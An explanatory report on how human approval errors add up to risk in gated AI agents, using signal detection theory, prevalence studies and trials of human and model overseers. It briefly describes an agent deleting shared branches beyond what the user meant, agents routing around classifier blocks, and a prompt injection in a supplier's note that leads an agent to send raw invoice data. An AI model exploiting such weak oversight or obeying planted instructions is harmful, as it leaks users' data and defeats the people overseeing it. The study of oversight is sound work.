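# How human approval errors add up to system-level risk in gated AI agents

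## What does an approval gate do, and which errors matter?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or making payments. Some of these actions can do lasting damage, so many agents need a person's approval before taking them. An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person, called the approver, allows or rejects it. Policy documents usually call this arrangement "human in the loop".

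Approvers sometimes approve a harmful action and sometimes refuse a safe one. An agent may propose hundreds of actions during one task, and whoever deploys it needs to know how much harm the whole run is likely to do. Simple probability models relate that harm to the error rates for single decisions.

### From proposal to execution

An agent works in a loop in which a language model reads the task and the results so far, then proposes the next step as a tool call (a structured request to run a command or use a service). An approval gate makes the surrounding software hold the call until someone answers, instead of executing it at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research papers and commercial products, treats this pause as the distinguishing feature of runtime approval. The simplest interface offers "allow" and "deny"; some products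 add intermediate answers, such as a warning or a demand for stronger authentication.

A guard may screen proposed actions before they reach the approver. A guard is an automated rule or classifier that scores each action, then lets it run, blocks it, or escalates it to the approver. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order. Deny rules come first and block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions run, and the remaining actions go to the approver. The rules sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do.

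Designs differ in how they use the three outcomes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a guard that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and compares it with a threshold. Actions below the threshold run and all others go to the approver, so this guard never blocks anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes nearly the opposite design. Fixed rules pass routine actions, a classifier runs or blocks the rest, and the agent looks for another route after a block. The system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent with no guard sends every action to the approver.

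The first of three ordinary cases an approver faces is a shell command, a text instruction to the computer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy handles these commands. Reading a file needs no approval, but running a shell command does, and the prompt explains complex commands in plain language, for example that a backup command will copy a database without modifying it. Many products show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In CodeBuddy, approval of a shell command can also hold permanently for that command or project, so one careless approval may cover many later actions.

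Payments are easier to sort because the rule for requiring approval can be a single number. IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a preset amount.

Deletions are harder because the harm often depends on what the user meant. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. The same command would have been safe if the user had explicitly asked to delete the branches on the server.

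Official guidance recommends approval gates for actions where a mistake could do serious damage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends approval checkpoints for actions such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. It also says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. IMDA also recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as access to a database outside the agent's normal work, and recommends that systems refuse by default when no approver is reachable.

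### Counting the errors

Let N be the number of actions an agent proposes in a run, and let q, the base rate, be the share of them that are harmful. An approver makes a false accept by approving a harmful action and a false reject by refusing a safe one. The false accept rate, m, is the share of harmful actions shown to the approver that are approved, and the catch rate is 1 − m. The false reject rate, f, is the share of safe actions shown to the approver that are refused.

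An invented example will serve throughout. An agent proposes N = 1,000 actions, of which q = 0.5% are harmful, and every action goes to the approver. The approver has m = 20% and f = 5%. None of these figures is an estimate of how real people perform. The expected counts are:

| | Approver approves, action runs | Approver refuses, action does not run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | False accepts: N·q·m = 1 | Catches: N·q·(1 − m) = 4 | N·q = 5 |
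| Safe action | Correct approvals: N·(1 − q)·(1 − f) = 945.25 | False rejects: N·(1 − q)·f = 49.75 | N·(1 − q) = 995 |
| Total | 946.25 | 53.75 | 1,000 |

On average, one harmful action runs and the approver rejects about 50 safe ones. The fractions arise because these are averages over many such runs; the counts in any single run are whole numbers that vary around the averages.

In the example, the approver misses a fifth of the harmful actions, even though only about one approval in 946 (0.1%) lets one through. The overall approval rate is therefore a poor measure of m. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the figure cannot establish it, because with a base rate of 0.5% even a perfect approver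 would approve 99.5% of requests. If the approver in the example stopped catching harmful actions, m would rise from 20% to 100%, but the approval rate would rise only from 94.6% to 95.0%. IMDA recommends that organisations track how often approvers reject or modify actions, since a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. Good review also produces a low rate when harmful actions are rare, so an auditor needs test cases with known answers to tell the two apart.

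The two rates are also linked, because both depend on the approver's sensitivity (how well they can tell harmful actions from safe ones) and criterion (how suspicious an action must look before they refuse it).

Guards also make errors, and the literature uses similar names for them. Anthropic defines a false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions its classifier lets through, and a false-positive rate as the share of benign actions it blocks. These are the guard's counterparts of m and f. Turan uses "false alarm" for a different error, in which the guard escalates a safe action. The approver may still approve the action, but reviewing it takes time.

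A guard can also assess actions individually, whereas the base rate, q, averages over all actions. The action risk, p, is the probability that a particular proposed action is harmful, given the information the guard has about it. Within the same run, and so with the same q, a bulk deletion on a shared server may have a p of several percent while an edit to a draft has a p near zero.

All these definitions assume that someone can say which actions are harmful, and people may not agree. Turan had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the base rate would be about 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels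 and 64% by the cautious reviewer's. The reviewers were simulated and Turan weighted the set towards hard cases, so agreement on everyday actions is probably higher. Still, any reported value of q or m depends on who labelled the actions.

### Costs, and two measures of risk

Three more symbols turn the counts into costs. L is the loss from a harmful action that runs, B is the value lost when the approver refuses a safe action, and k is the cost of one review, mostly in time and attention. If every action goes to the approver, the expected cost of a run is

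N·q·m·L + N·(1 − q)·f·B + N·k.

The first term is the expected harm, the second is the work lost to needless refusals, and the third is the burden of asking for approval.

A single value for L is a simplification. Anthropic graded the severity of harm in real coding sessions from 0 (fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company), with deleting rows from a production database at 7. Turan weights running a forbidden action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and running one that merely needed approval 5 times as heavily, but chose these weights rather than measuring them. B also varies. It is small if the agent can find another route, as Anthropic reports its agent usually does after a mistaken block, and large if the refusal ends the task. Treating k as constant is doubtful too, because each review can tire the reviewer and make later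 reviews worse.

"System-level risk" can mean expected harm, N·q·m·L, which is the average loss over many runs, or the probability that the agent carries out at least one harmful action. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The distinction matters because two agents can have the same expected harm but different probabilities of causing any. Suppose one agent carries out exactly one harmful action in every run, and another carries out ten in every tenth run and none in the others. Both average one per run, so their expected harm is the same if each action causes the same loss. But the probability of at least one harmful action in a randomly chosen run is 100% for the first agent and 10% for the second.

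Expected harm is the right measure when losses add up and the operator can absorb them, such as mistaken refunds or files that must be restored from backup. It has the same units as B and k, so an operator can weigh it against the cost of refusals and reviews. The expected total is the sum of the expected losses from each decision, whether or not the approver's mistakes come in clusters.

The probability of at least one harmful action is the better measure when the first one is ruinous and a second would hardly make things worse, as when an agent publishes a company's private keys or destroys the only copy of a database. An average over many runs means little to an operator who will not complete many. Because the probability ignores severity, it makes sense only for a class of harms defined in advance. Calculating it also requires knowing whether misses are independent, which becomes important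 as runs grow longer.

### Why approving everything is hard to sustain

In the running example, a person reads all 1,000 requests. At thirty seconds each, that takes more than eight hours, during which the agent is idle. The term N·k grows with every action, and agents are taking on longer tasks. Anthropic says its current models are practical to leave running for hours.

Researchers and official bodies now say that this kind of review does not scale. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. They add that, for each decision, the approver has to judge the action as an expert would, keep track of a plan with many steps and remember what the agent has already done. Their position paper rests largely on earlier research into automation, but the cyber agencies behind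 the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. IMDA, which wants people to remain accountable for what agents do, concedes that continuous oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cannot show how common such failures are among all users, but Anthropic's usage data show that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, which suggests that switching them off is widespread. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on most of its individual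 and team plans. It said developers were having to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells the agent and gains when it runs without interruption, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Switching off the prompts reduces k and f in the table to zero and raises m to 100%, so all five harmful actions run unless another safeguard intervenes.

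## How does an approver trade false accepts against false rejects?

An approver can let fewer harmful actions through by refusing anything that looks slightly odd, but will then refuse more safe actions too. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off using two separate quantities: how well the approver can tell harmful actions from safe ones, and how much suspicion the approver needs before refusing.

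### Two curves and a cutoff

Suppose a single number, x, represents how suspicious a proposed action looks to the approver. A safe action, such as a clean-up script, can look alarming, and a harmful action can look routine. In the standard model, the values of x for safe actions form a bell curve, and the values for harmful actions form a second bell curve further to the right. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their peaks is the sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"). At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the approver can only guess. At d′ = 4 they hardly overlap.

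The approver refuses every action whose x lies above a cutoff and approves the rest. If zero on the scale lies midway between the peaks, the safe curve has its mean at −d′/2 and the harmful curve at +d′/2. The position of the cutoff on this scale is the criterion, c. At c = 0 the two error rates are equal. A higher c means that an action must look more suspicious before the approver refuses it, so m rises and f falls. Each error rate is the part of a curve that lies on the wrong side of the cutoff:

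m = Φ(c − d′/2) and f = Φ(−c − d′/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

An auditor can also work backwards from observed error rates. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f) and c = −½ × [z(1 − m) + z(f)].

The approver in the running example has m = 20% and f = 5%, which gives d′ ≈ 2.5 and c ≈ 0.4. The formulas fail when an observed rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) replace a rate of 100% over N cases with 1 − 1/(2N). Under that rule, an approver who refuses all 20 harmful actions in a test gets a catch rate of 97.5%. Because the adjustment is a convention, a d′ based on only a few harmful test cases is rough.

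Moving the cutoff while d′ stays fixed traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the catch rate against f. An approver with d′ = 2 can catch 84% of harmful actions while refusing 16% of safe ones, or catch 44% while refusing 1.6%. An approver with d′ = 0 would have to refuse 84% of safe actions to catch 84% of harmful ones. Changing c reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both at once requires a higher d′.

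### The cheapest cutoff

The best point on the curve depends on the base rate, q, and on the costs of the two errors: L for a harmful action that runs, B for a safe one refused. For an action with impression x, refusing is cheaper than approving when

P(harmful | x) × L > P(safe | x) × B.

Let h(x) and s(x) be the heights of the harmful and safe curves at x. By Bayes' rule, the two probabilities are in the ratio q·h(x) to (1 − q)·s(x). The approver should therefore refuse when

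h(x)/s(x) > β*, where β* = ((1 − q)/q) × (B/L).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times likelier this impression is to come from a harmful action than from a safe one. For bell curves with means at ±d′/2 and a standard deviation of 1, it equals e^(d′x), so the best cutoff is

c* = ln β*/d′.

The cost of a review, k, drops out because the approver has to read the request either way. The result is a theorem, so it is exact if its assumptions hold. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the general version, with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes, and note that β* is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best point. As *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out, ln β* is the sum of one term for rarity and one for error costs.

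The table shows the best cutoff for two agents that each propose 10,000 actions, assuming that the approver has d′ = 2 and that approving a harmful action is 100 times as bad as mistakenly refusing a safe one.

| | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| β* | 0.99 | 9.99 |
| Best criterion, c* | about 0 | 1.15 |
| False accept rate, m | 16% | 56% |
| False reject rate, f | 16% | 1.6% |
| Harmful actions proposed | 100 | 10 |
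| Harmful actions approved | 16 | 5.6 |
| Safe actions refused | 1,583 | 157 |
| Share of all requests approved | 83% | 98% |

At q = 1%, safe actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. This almost exactly offsets treating a false accept as 100 times as bad as a false reject, so the cutoff sits midway between the curves. At q = 0.1%, safe actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a moderately suspicious request is much more likely to be a false alarm.

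A good approver should therefore miss a larger share of harmful actions when the agent is safer and proposes fewer of them. If the approver kept the old cutoff after q fell to 0.1%, they would stop about four more harmful actions, avoiding a loss of 400 times B, but would refuse about 1,430 more safe actions, adding a loss of 1,430 times B. Approving 98% of requests is the best this approver can do, so neither frequent approval nor a measured m of 56% would prove negligence.

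Observed error rates allow a better test, because an operator can use them to calculate the ratio of L to B at which the approver's cutoff would be best. In the running example, c = 0.4 and d′ = 2.5 imply β = e^1.0, or about 2.7. With q = 0.5%, that cutoff is best only if L is about 73 times B. An operator who believes that a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal can conclude that this approver is too lenient.

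Whether a high miss rate is justified depends heavily on L/B. If L/B were 10,000 instead of 100, the best approver at q = 0.1% would miss only 1.6% of harmful actions but refuse 56% of safe ones, which few users would tolerate. Better information would help more than a different cutoff. With L/B at 100, raising d′ from 2 to 3 cuts the best approver's misses from 56% to 23% and slightly reduces mistaken refusals.

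### What people do when harm is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiment (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers searched images that somewhat resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the comparison with 20 adults who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Among the ten who could not correct their first answer, misses rose from 10% to 19% to 31% as the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 10% to 2%. False alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. By the formulas above, d′ is about 3.7 in all three conditions, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. By this measure, the observers could still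 tell images with a tool from those without one equally well, but they were less ready to report a tool.

The other ten could press a key during the next image to reverse their last answer, and their final miss rates were only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses were slips, in which the observer had noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". Because c is computed from error rates, it doesn't show whether misses came from such slips or from a deliberately high cutoff. At an approval gate, a short delay before an approved action runs might let the approver correct slips, but it would do little for actions the approver had misjudged.

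Later clinical evidence suggests that the low-prevalence effect also occurs in radiologists. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted this because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their own observers took under three. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they read the same 100 cases as a single set. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

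Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but had no reliable effect on d′ (0.13). They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the true average may be below 1.80.

How often people miss a target depends on how rare that particular kind of target is, as well as on the overall base rate. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game about airport security, in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who often sees mildly risky file edits might likewise miss the one request that would leak a password.

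Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prize money. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Participants also judged images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and they received feedback and competed for the prizes on these. The researchers set the share of blasts among the feedback images at either 20% or 50%.

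When 20% of the images with feedback showed blasts, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. At 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the mix of images that needed labels was unchanged. The participants evidently set their cutoff by the base rate they experienced. An operator might be able to lower an approver's cutoff in the same way, by adding known harmful actions to the queue and giving feedback on them.

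### Why the cutoff moves too little

Researchers have also long found that people adjust their cutoff less than they should when base rates or payoffs change, an effect called "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list examples from industrial inspection, dental images and military target detection.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured the shortfall in a task much like an approval gate. Sixty students accepted or rejected simulated factory items by judging the length of a rectangle, aided by a red or green light from an automated classifier. With the more accurate of two classifiers, an item was 82% likely to be defective when the light was red and 9% likely when it was green. Students with d′ = 1 should have moved their cutoff by 3.9 standard deviations between the two colours with this classifier, but moved it by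 2.0. The shift was also too small in two of the three other combinations of student sensitivity and classifier, and about right in the third.

Newer experiments also found that people move their cutoff too little. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026), the average cutoff was less extreme than the ideal in all five conditions, each with about 200 participants. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) found that people with and without autism fell further short of the ideal as the evidence became weaker. One possible reason is that the best cutoff, c*, equals ln β* divided by d′, so a person who can barely tell the cases apart has to move the cutoff furthest.

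The prevalence effect and sluggish beta are compatible. When targets are rare, the best cutoff misses a larger share of them, so people can miss more targets (the prevalence effect) and still move their cutoff less than they should (sluggish beta). In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, lowering prevalence from 50% to 2% should have raised the cutoff, c, by about 1.04 if observers weighed misses against false alarms as before. It rose by about 0.78, three quarters of that amount.

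The labelling experiment shows the same gap more clearly, because the yes-or-no contests rewarded accuracy and so counted misses and false alarms equally. The participants' error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4, whereas the best cutoff for accuracy was about 0.9. At that cutoff they would have missed about 58% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 5% of other cells. Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for probabilities, then corrected each person's answers using the images with known outcomes. The corrected answers missed around 60% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of other cells, close to the formula's predictions. Under the contest's rules, the participants should therefore have accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. A hospital would judge differently, because missing a cancer is far worse for it than raising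 a false alarm.

Approvers who adjust c too slowly do worse whether q, the agent's base rate of harmful actions, falls or rises. In the worked example, an approver who keeps c at 0 after q falls to 0.1% causes a total loss of about 1,740 times B over 10,000 actions, while approving everything unread would lose only 1,000 times B. Slow adjustment endangers safety when q rises, for instance because an attacker has planted instructions in a document the agent reads. If q jumps from 0.1% to 1% and c stays at 1.15, 56 of every 100 harmful actions get through, compared with 16 at the best cutoff.

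### Language models as overseers

Some developers give the approver's job to a second language model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied d′ and c to five such overseers: two Claude models from Anthropic and three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In each of 19 tasks, the overseer had to accept or reject an assistant's recommendation of a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements. Each task had a correct version and a version that broke one requirement. The overseer always saw customer reviews that exposed the error.

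The researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken to check its answer. It ranged from no trace to a long one that included a claimed check of the requirement at issue. They also varied whether each review was labeled with the restaurant's name. They ran each combination three times and got 4,551 usable judgments.

The overseers' average catch rate stayed at 99% or above even when they saw a confident trace, but f rose. Without labels on the reviews, they rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no trace and 60% when they saw the longest one. Average d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the longer traces made the overseers more suspicious without making them worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

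The three open-weight models accounted for most of the change:

| Share of correct recommendations rejected | Unlabelled reviews, no trace | Unlabelled reviews, longest trace | Labelled reviews, longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The rates for the two Claude models changed much less when reviews were unlabelled, rising from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. In about 60% of the mistaken rejections without labels, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews eliminated this reason. In many of the remaining rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that it was met. The worst overseer, Qwen3-Next-80B, reported nearly the same average confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation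 (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9), so its self-reported confidence did not help identify its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues calculate that showing a detailed trace instead of none is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection, assuming that half of the recommendations are flawed. In the running example, where safe actions outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, a miss would have to be about 3,000 times as harmful to justify the detailed trace at the same error rates.

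Half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong and the evidence was always in view, so these overseers may behave differently when errors are rare or hidden. The experiment also had no human participants, and people may react differently to long traces.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that the two bell curves have equal spread. This is doubtful for agent actions, because some harmful commands are blatant and others look ordinary, such as the "python3 setup.py" prompt that can run any code. If the harmful curve is wider, d′ depends on where the approver sets the cutoff. Suppose the safe curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful curve has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. An approver with a cutoff at 1 has f = 16% and m = 31%, and the standard formula gives d′ = 1.5. If the same approver raises the cutoff to 2, then f = 2.3%, m = 50% and the formula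 gives d′ = 2.0, although their ability hasn't changed. An auditor can check for this by asking approvers how sure they are of each answer, which yields several points on the ROC curve instead of one.

Errors on different cases may not be independent either. Fleck and Mitroff's observers answered 231 milliseconds faster before a miss than before a hit, and slowed down after a miss. Misses may therefore cluster in periods when people answer too quickly, in which case a single m for the whole session would not show how much the risk varies. Different people can also make the same errors. In earlier laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individual students missed 51% of blasts when only 10% of cells were blasts, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. When reviewers share a bias, adding more of them gives less protection than their number suggests.

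The formula for β* needs values for q, L and B, which operators rarely have. An error in the cost ratio moves the cutoff as much as an equal error in the odds of harm. At d′ = 2, a tenfold error in either moves it by 1.15, the whole distance between the two worked cases. People also may not weigh costs as the formula requires. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when a target's rarity and its reward had opposing effects, rarity influenced the search more.

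Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the person deciding and the system as a whole face the same payoffs. An approver waiting for a task to finish bears the full consequences of a mistaken refusal, but an employer or a stranger may bear most of the harm from a mistaken approval. At q = 1%, an approver with d′ = 2 who bears only a tenth of L would choose a cutoff that misses about 56% of harmful actions, while the operator would want one that misses 16%. Such an approver may be attentive and consistent, and training them to recognize harmful actions better would not remove the conflict of interest.

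Finally, the two curves assume a fixed line between harmful and safe. Turan's simulated reviewers drew that line in such different places that the best cutoffs for the cautious and the pragmatic reviewer would be 0.7 standard deviations apart, with d′ = 2 and the same error weights for both. The line can also move within one person. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorting items one at a time, without feedback, put more borderline items in a category as it became rarer. An approver of a very safe agent might similarly start refusing actions that once seemed fine, which is the reverse of the prevalence effect.

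Feedback appears to determine which of the two shifts occurs. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people shifted further towards missing rare targets when they got feedback after every answer. In tasks with road hazards and blood cells, withholding feedback removed that shift without reliably producing the opposite one. Approvers of agent actions often don't learn whether a decision was right, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate how much their miss rate rises as harm becomes rarer.

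## How often do real approvers miss dangerous actions?

A few studies have shown dangerous requests to people overseeing AI agents, and participants approved between a quarter and 86% of them. The rate depends on what the prompt displays, how common dangerous requests are and whether people are looking for them. The highest figure comes from a trial by Anthropic in which nobody had told participants to look for dangerous requests.

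### One dangerous prompt in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic published the trial in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, a prompt showing a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was recording.

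Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, so the miss rate m is 86.4%. With that many testers, sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Like real work and unlike most laboratory tasks, the design places a single dangerous request among many routine ones and puts them to people who are busy with something else. But the testers had little at stake. The code was not theirs, and anyone who guessed that the test environment held nothing of value had less reason to read closely than an engineer working on a live database. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them read more closely, though.

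Planted commands also differ from the mistakes an agent makes while trying to help. Those mistakes usually fit the task, like the branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log, so approvers might miss even more of them. Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product that came out ahead and published the result in a product announcement that does not list the commands. It calls the participants "professional testers" in the announcement but "paid developers" in its chart of the result, so their experience with such commands is unclear.

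The 86.4% figure applies to typical testers, and a determined reviewer may do far better. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic conceded that its classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

### Lost sensitivity or a higher cutoff?

The trial measured m but not f. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people refuse 3% of permission prompts, which gives a rough value for f. A catch rate of 13.6% and an f of 3% give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. Anthropic did not make this calculation or the ones that follow from it. By comparison, the approver in the running example has a d′ of 2.5.

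The d′ of 0.8 is probably low because it averages the prompts testers read with the many they approved or rejected without reading. A value this low would normally mean that dangerous and safe commands look much alike, which is hard to believe here because the dangerous commands were chosen for being clearly dangerous.

The 3% refusal rate is also a weak estimate of f. It comes from different people, working on their own projects and seeing different commands. Some of their refusals must have stopped harmful actions, and others had nothing to do with safety. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, presumably often because they want something changed, and they may refuse commands for the same reason. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, which implies a refusal rate of 7%. With f at 7%, d′ would be only 0.4, compared with 1.2 if f were 1%.

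The fall from 17% to 5% has at least two explanations, with different implications for a tired approver. The table shows the calculation for each, with f at 3% early in the session.

| | Early in the session | After 50 or more prompts, if f stays at 3% | After 50 or more prompts, if d′ stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| Safe commands refused (f) | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
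| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

If f stays at 3%, testers refuse 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. They have almost lost the ability to tell the two apart, so a refusal late in the session carries very little information. If d′ stays at 0.9, they can still tell the difference as well as before but need much stronger signs of danger before they refuse. Refusals become rare, but testers are still ten times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one.

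Refusal rates for ordinary prompts at each point in the session would distinguish between these explanations. Among 1,000 safe prompts shown late in sessions, we would expect about 30 refusals if f is constant and about five if d′ is constant. Testers who reached the fiftieth prompt had already answered dozens of ordinary ones, so the trial should have produced this data, but Anthropic's announcement reports refusals only for the dangerous command.

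Testers may also have stopped reading many of the prompts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that routine decisions encourage quick, automatic judgment and that people do not easily switch to careful reasoning mid-task. Suppose that late in a session testers read only 30% as many prompts as before, judge those as they used to and approve the rest unread. Their catch rate would fall from 17% to 5%, and f would fall from 3% to 0.9%. Because 0.9% is so close to the 0.5% in the table, refusal rates alone would not be enough to tell whether testers had skipped prompts or raised their cutoff. Response times might be, since a tester who approves a prompt in half a second probably hasn't read it.

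This assumes that the same people would have caught fewer commands later on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, so part of the drop may reflect that difference rather than fatigue. Randomly assigning the position of the dangerous prompt, and counting everyone assigned to each position, would rule this out. Anthropic says only that the swap came partway through.

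### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A language model graded each session for severity, on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Explicitness matters because an action the user ordered, such as deleting a database, is not a failure of review.

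Anthropic looked for harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that rated 7 or above in severity, such as lost production data. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Manual sessions also had higher rates of unrequested harm at every other severity level tested.

These figures are not miss rates, because they leave out the harmful actions that people refused. They also don't measure how often serious harm occurs in Claude Code as a whole, since the flagged sessions were the suspicious ones. The comparison between the two modes also depends on how the flagging worked. For example, serious harm could occur in 63 of every 10,000 sessions under both modes. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of every 10,000 classifier sessions, including all the harmful ones, the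 shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic gives no flagging rates that would rule this out.

Users also chose their own mode. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a severity of 7 is possible. A person also may not have seen the action that caused harm in a manual session, because about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The production data are consistent with manual approval letting many dangerous actions through, but they are much weaker evidence than the trial.

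### Experiments that recorded both errors

Two smaller experiments measured f as well as m, both using a far higher share of harmful requests than an ordinary agent would make. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The tasks involved email, calendars, documents and purchasing. In one, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so only the earlier steps reveal that sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

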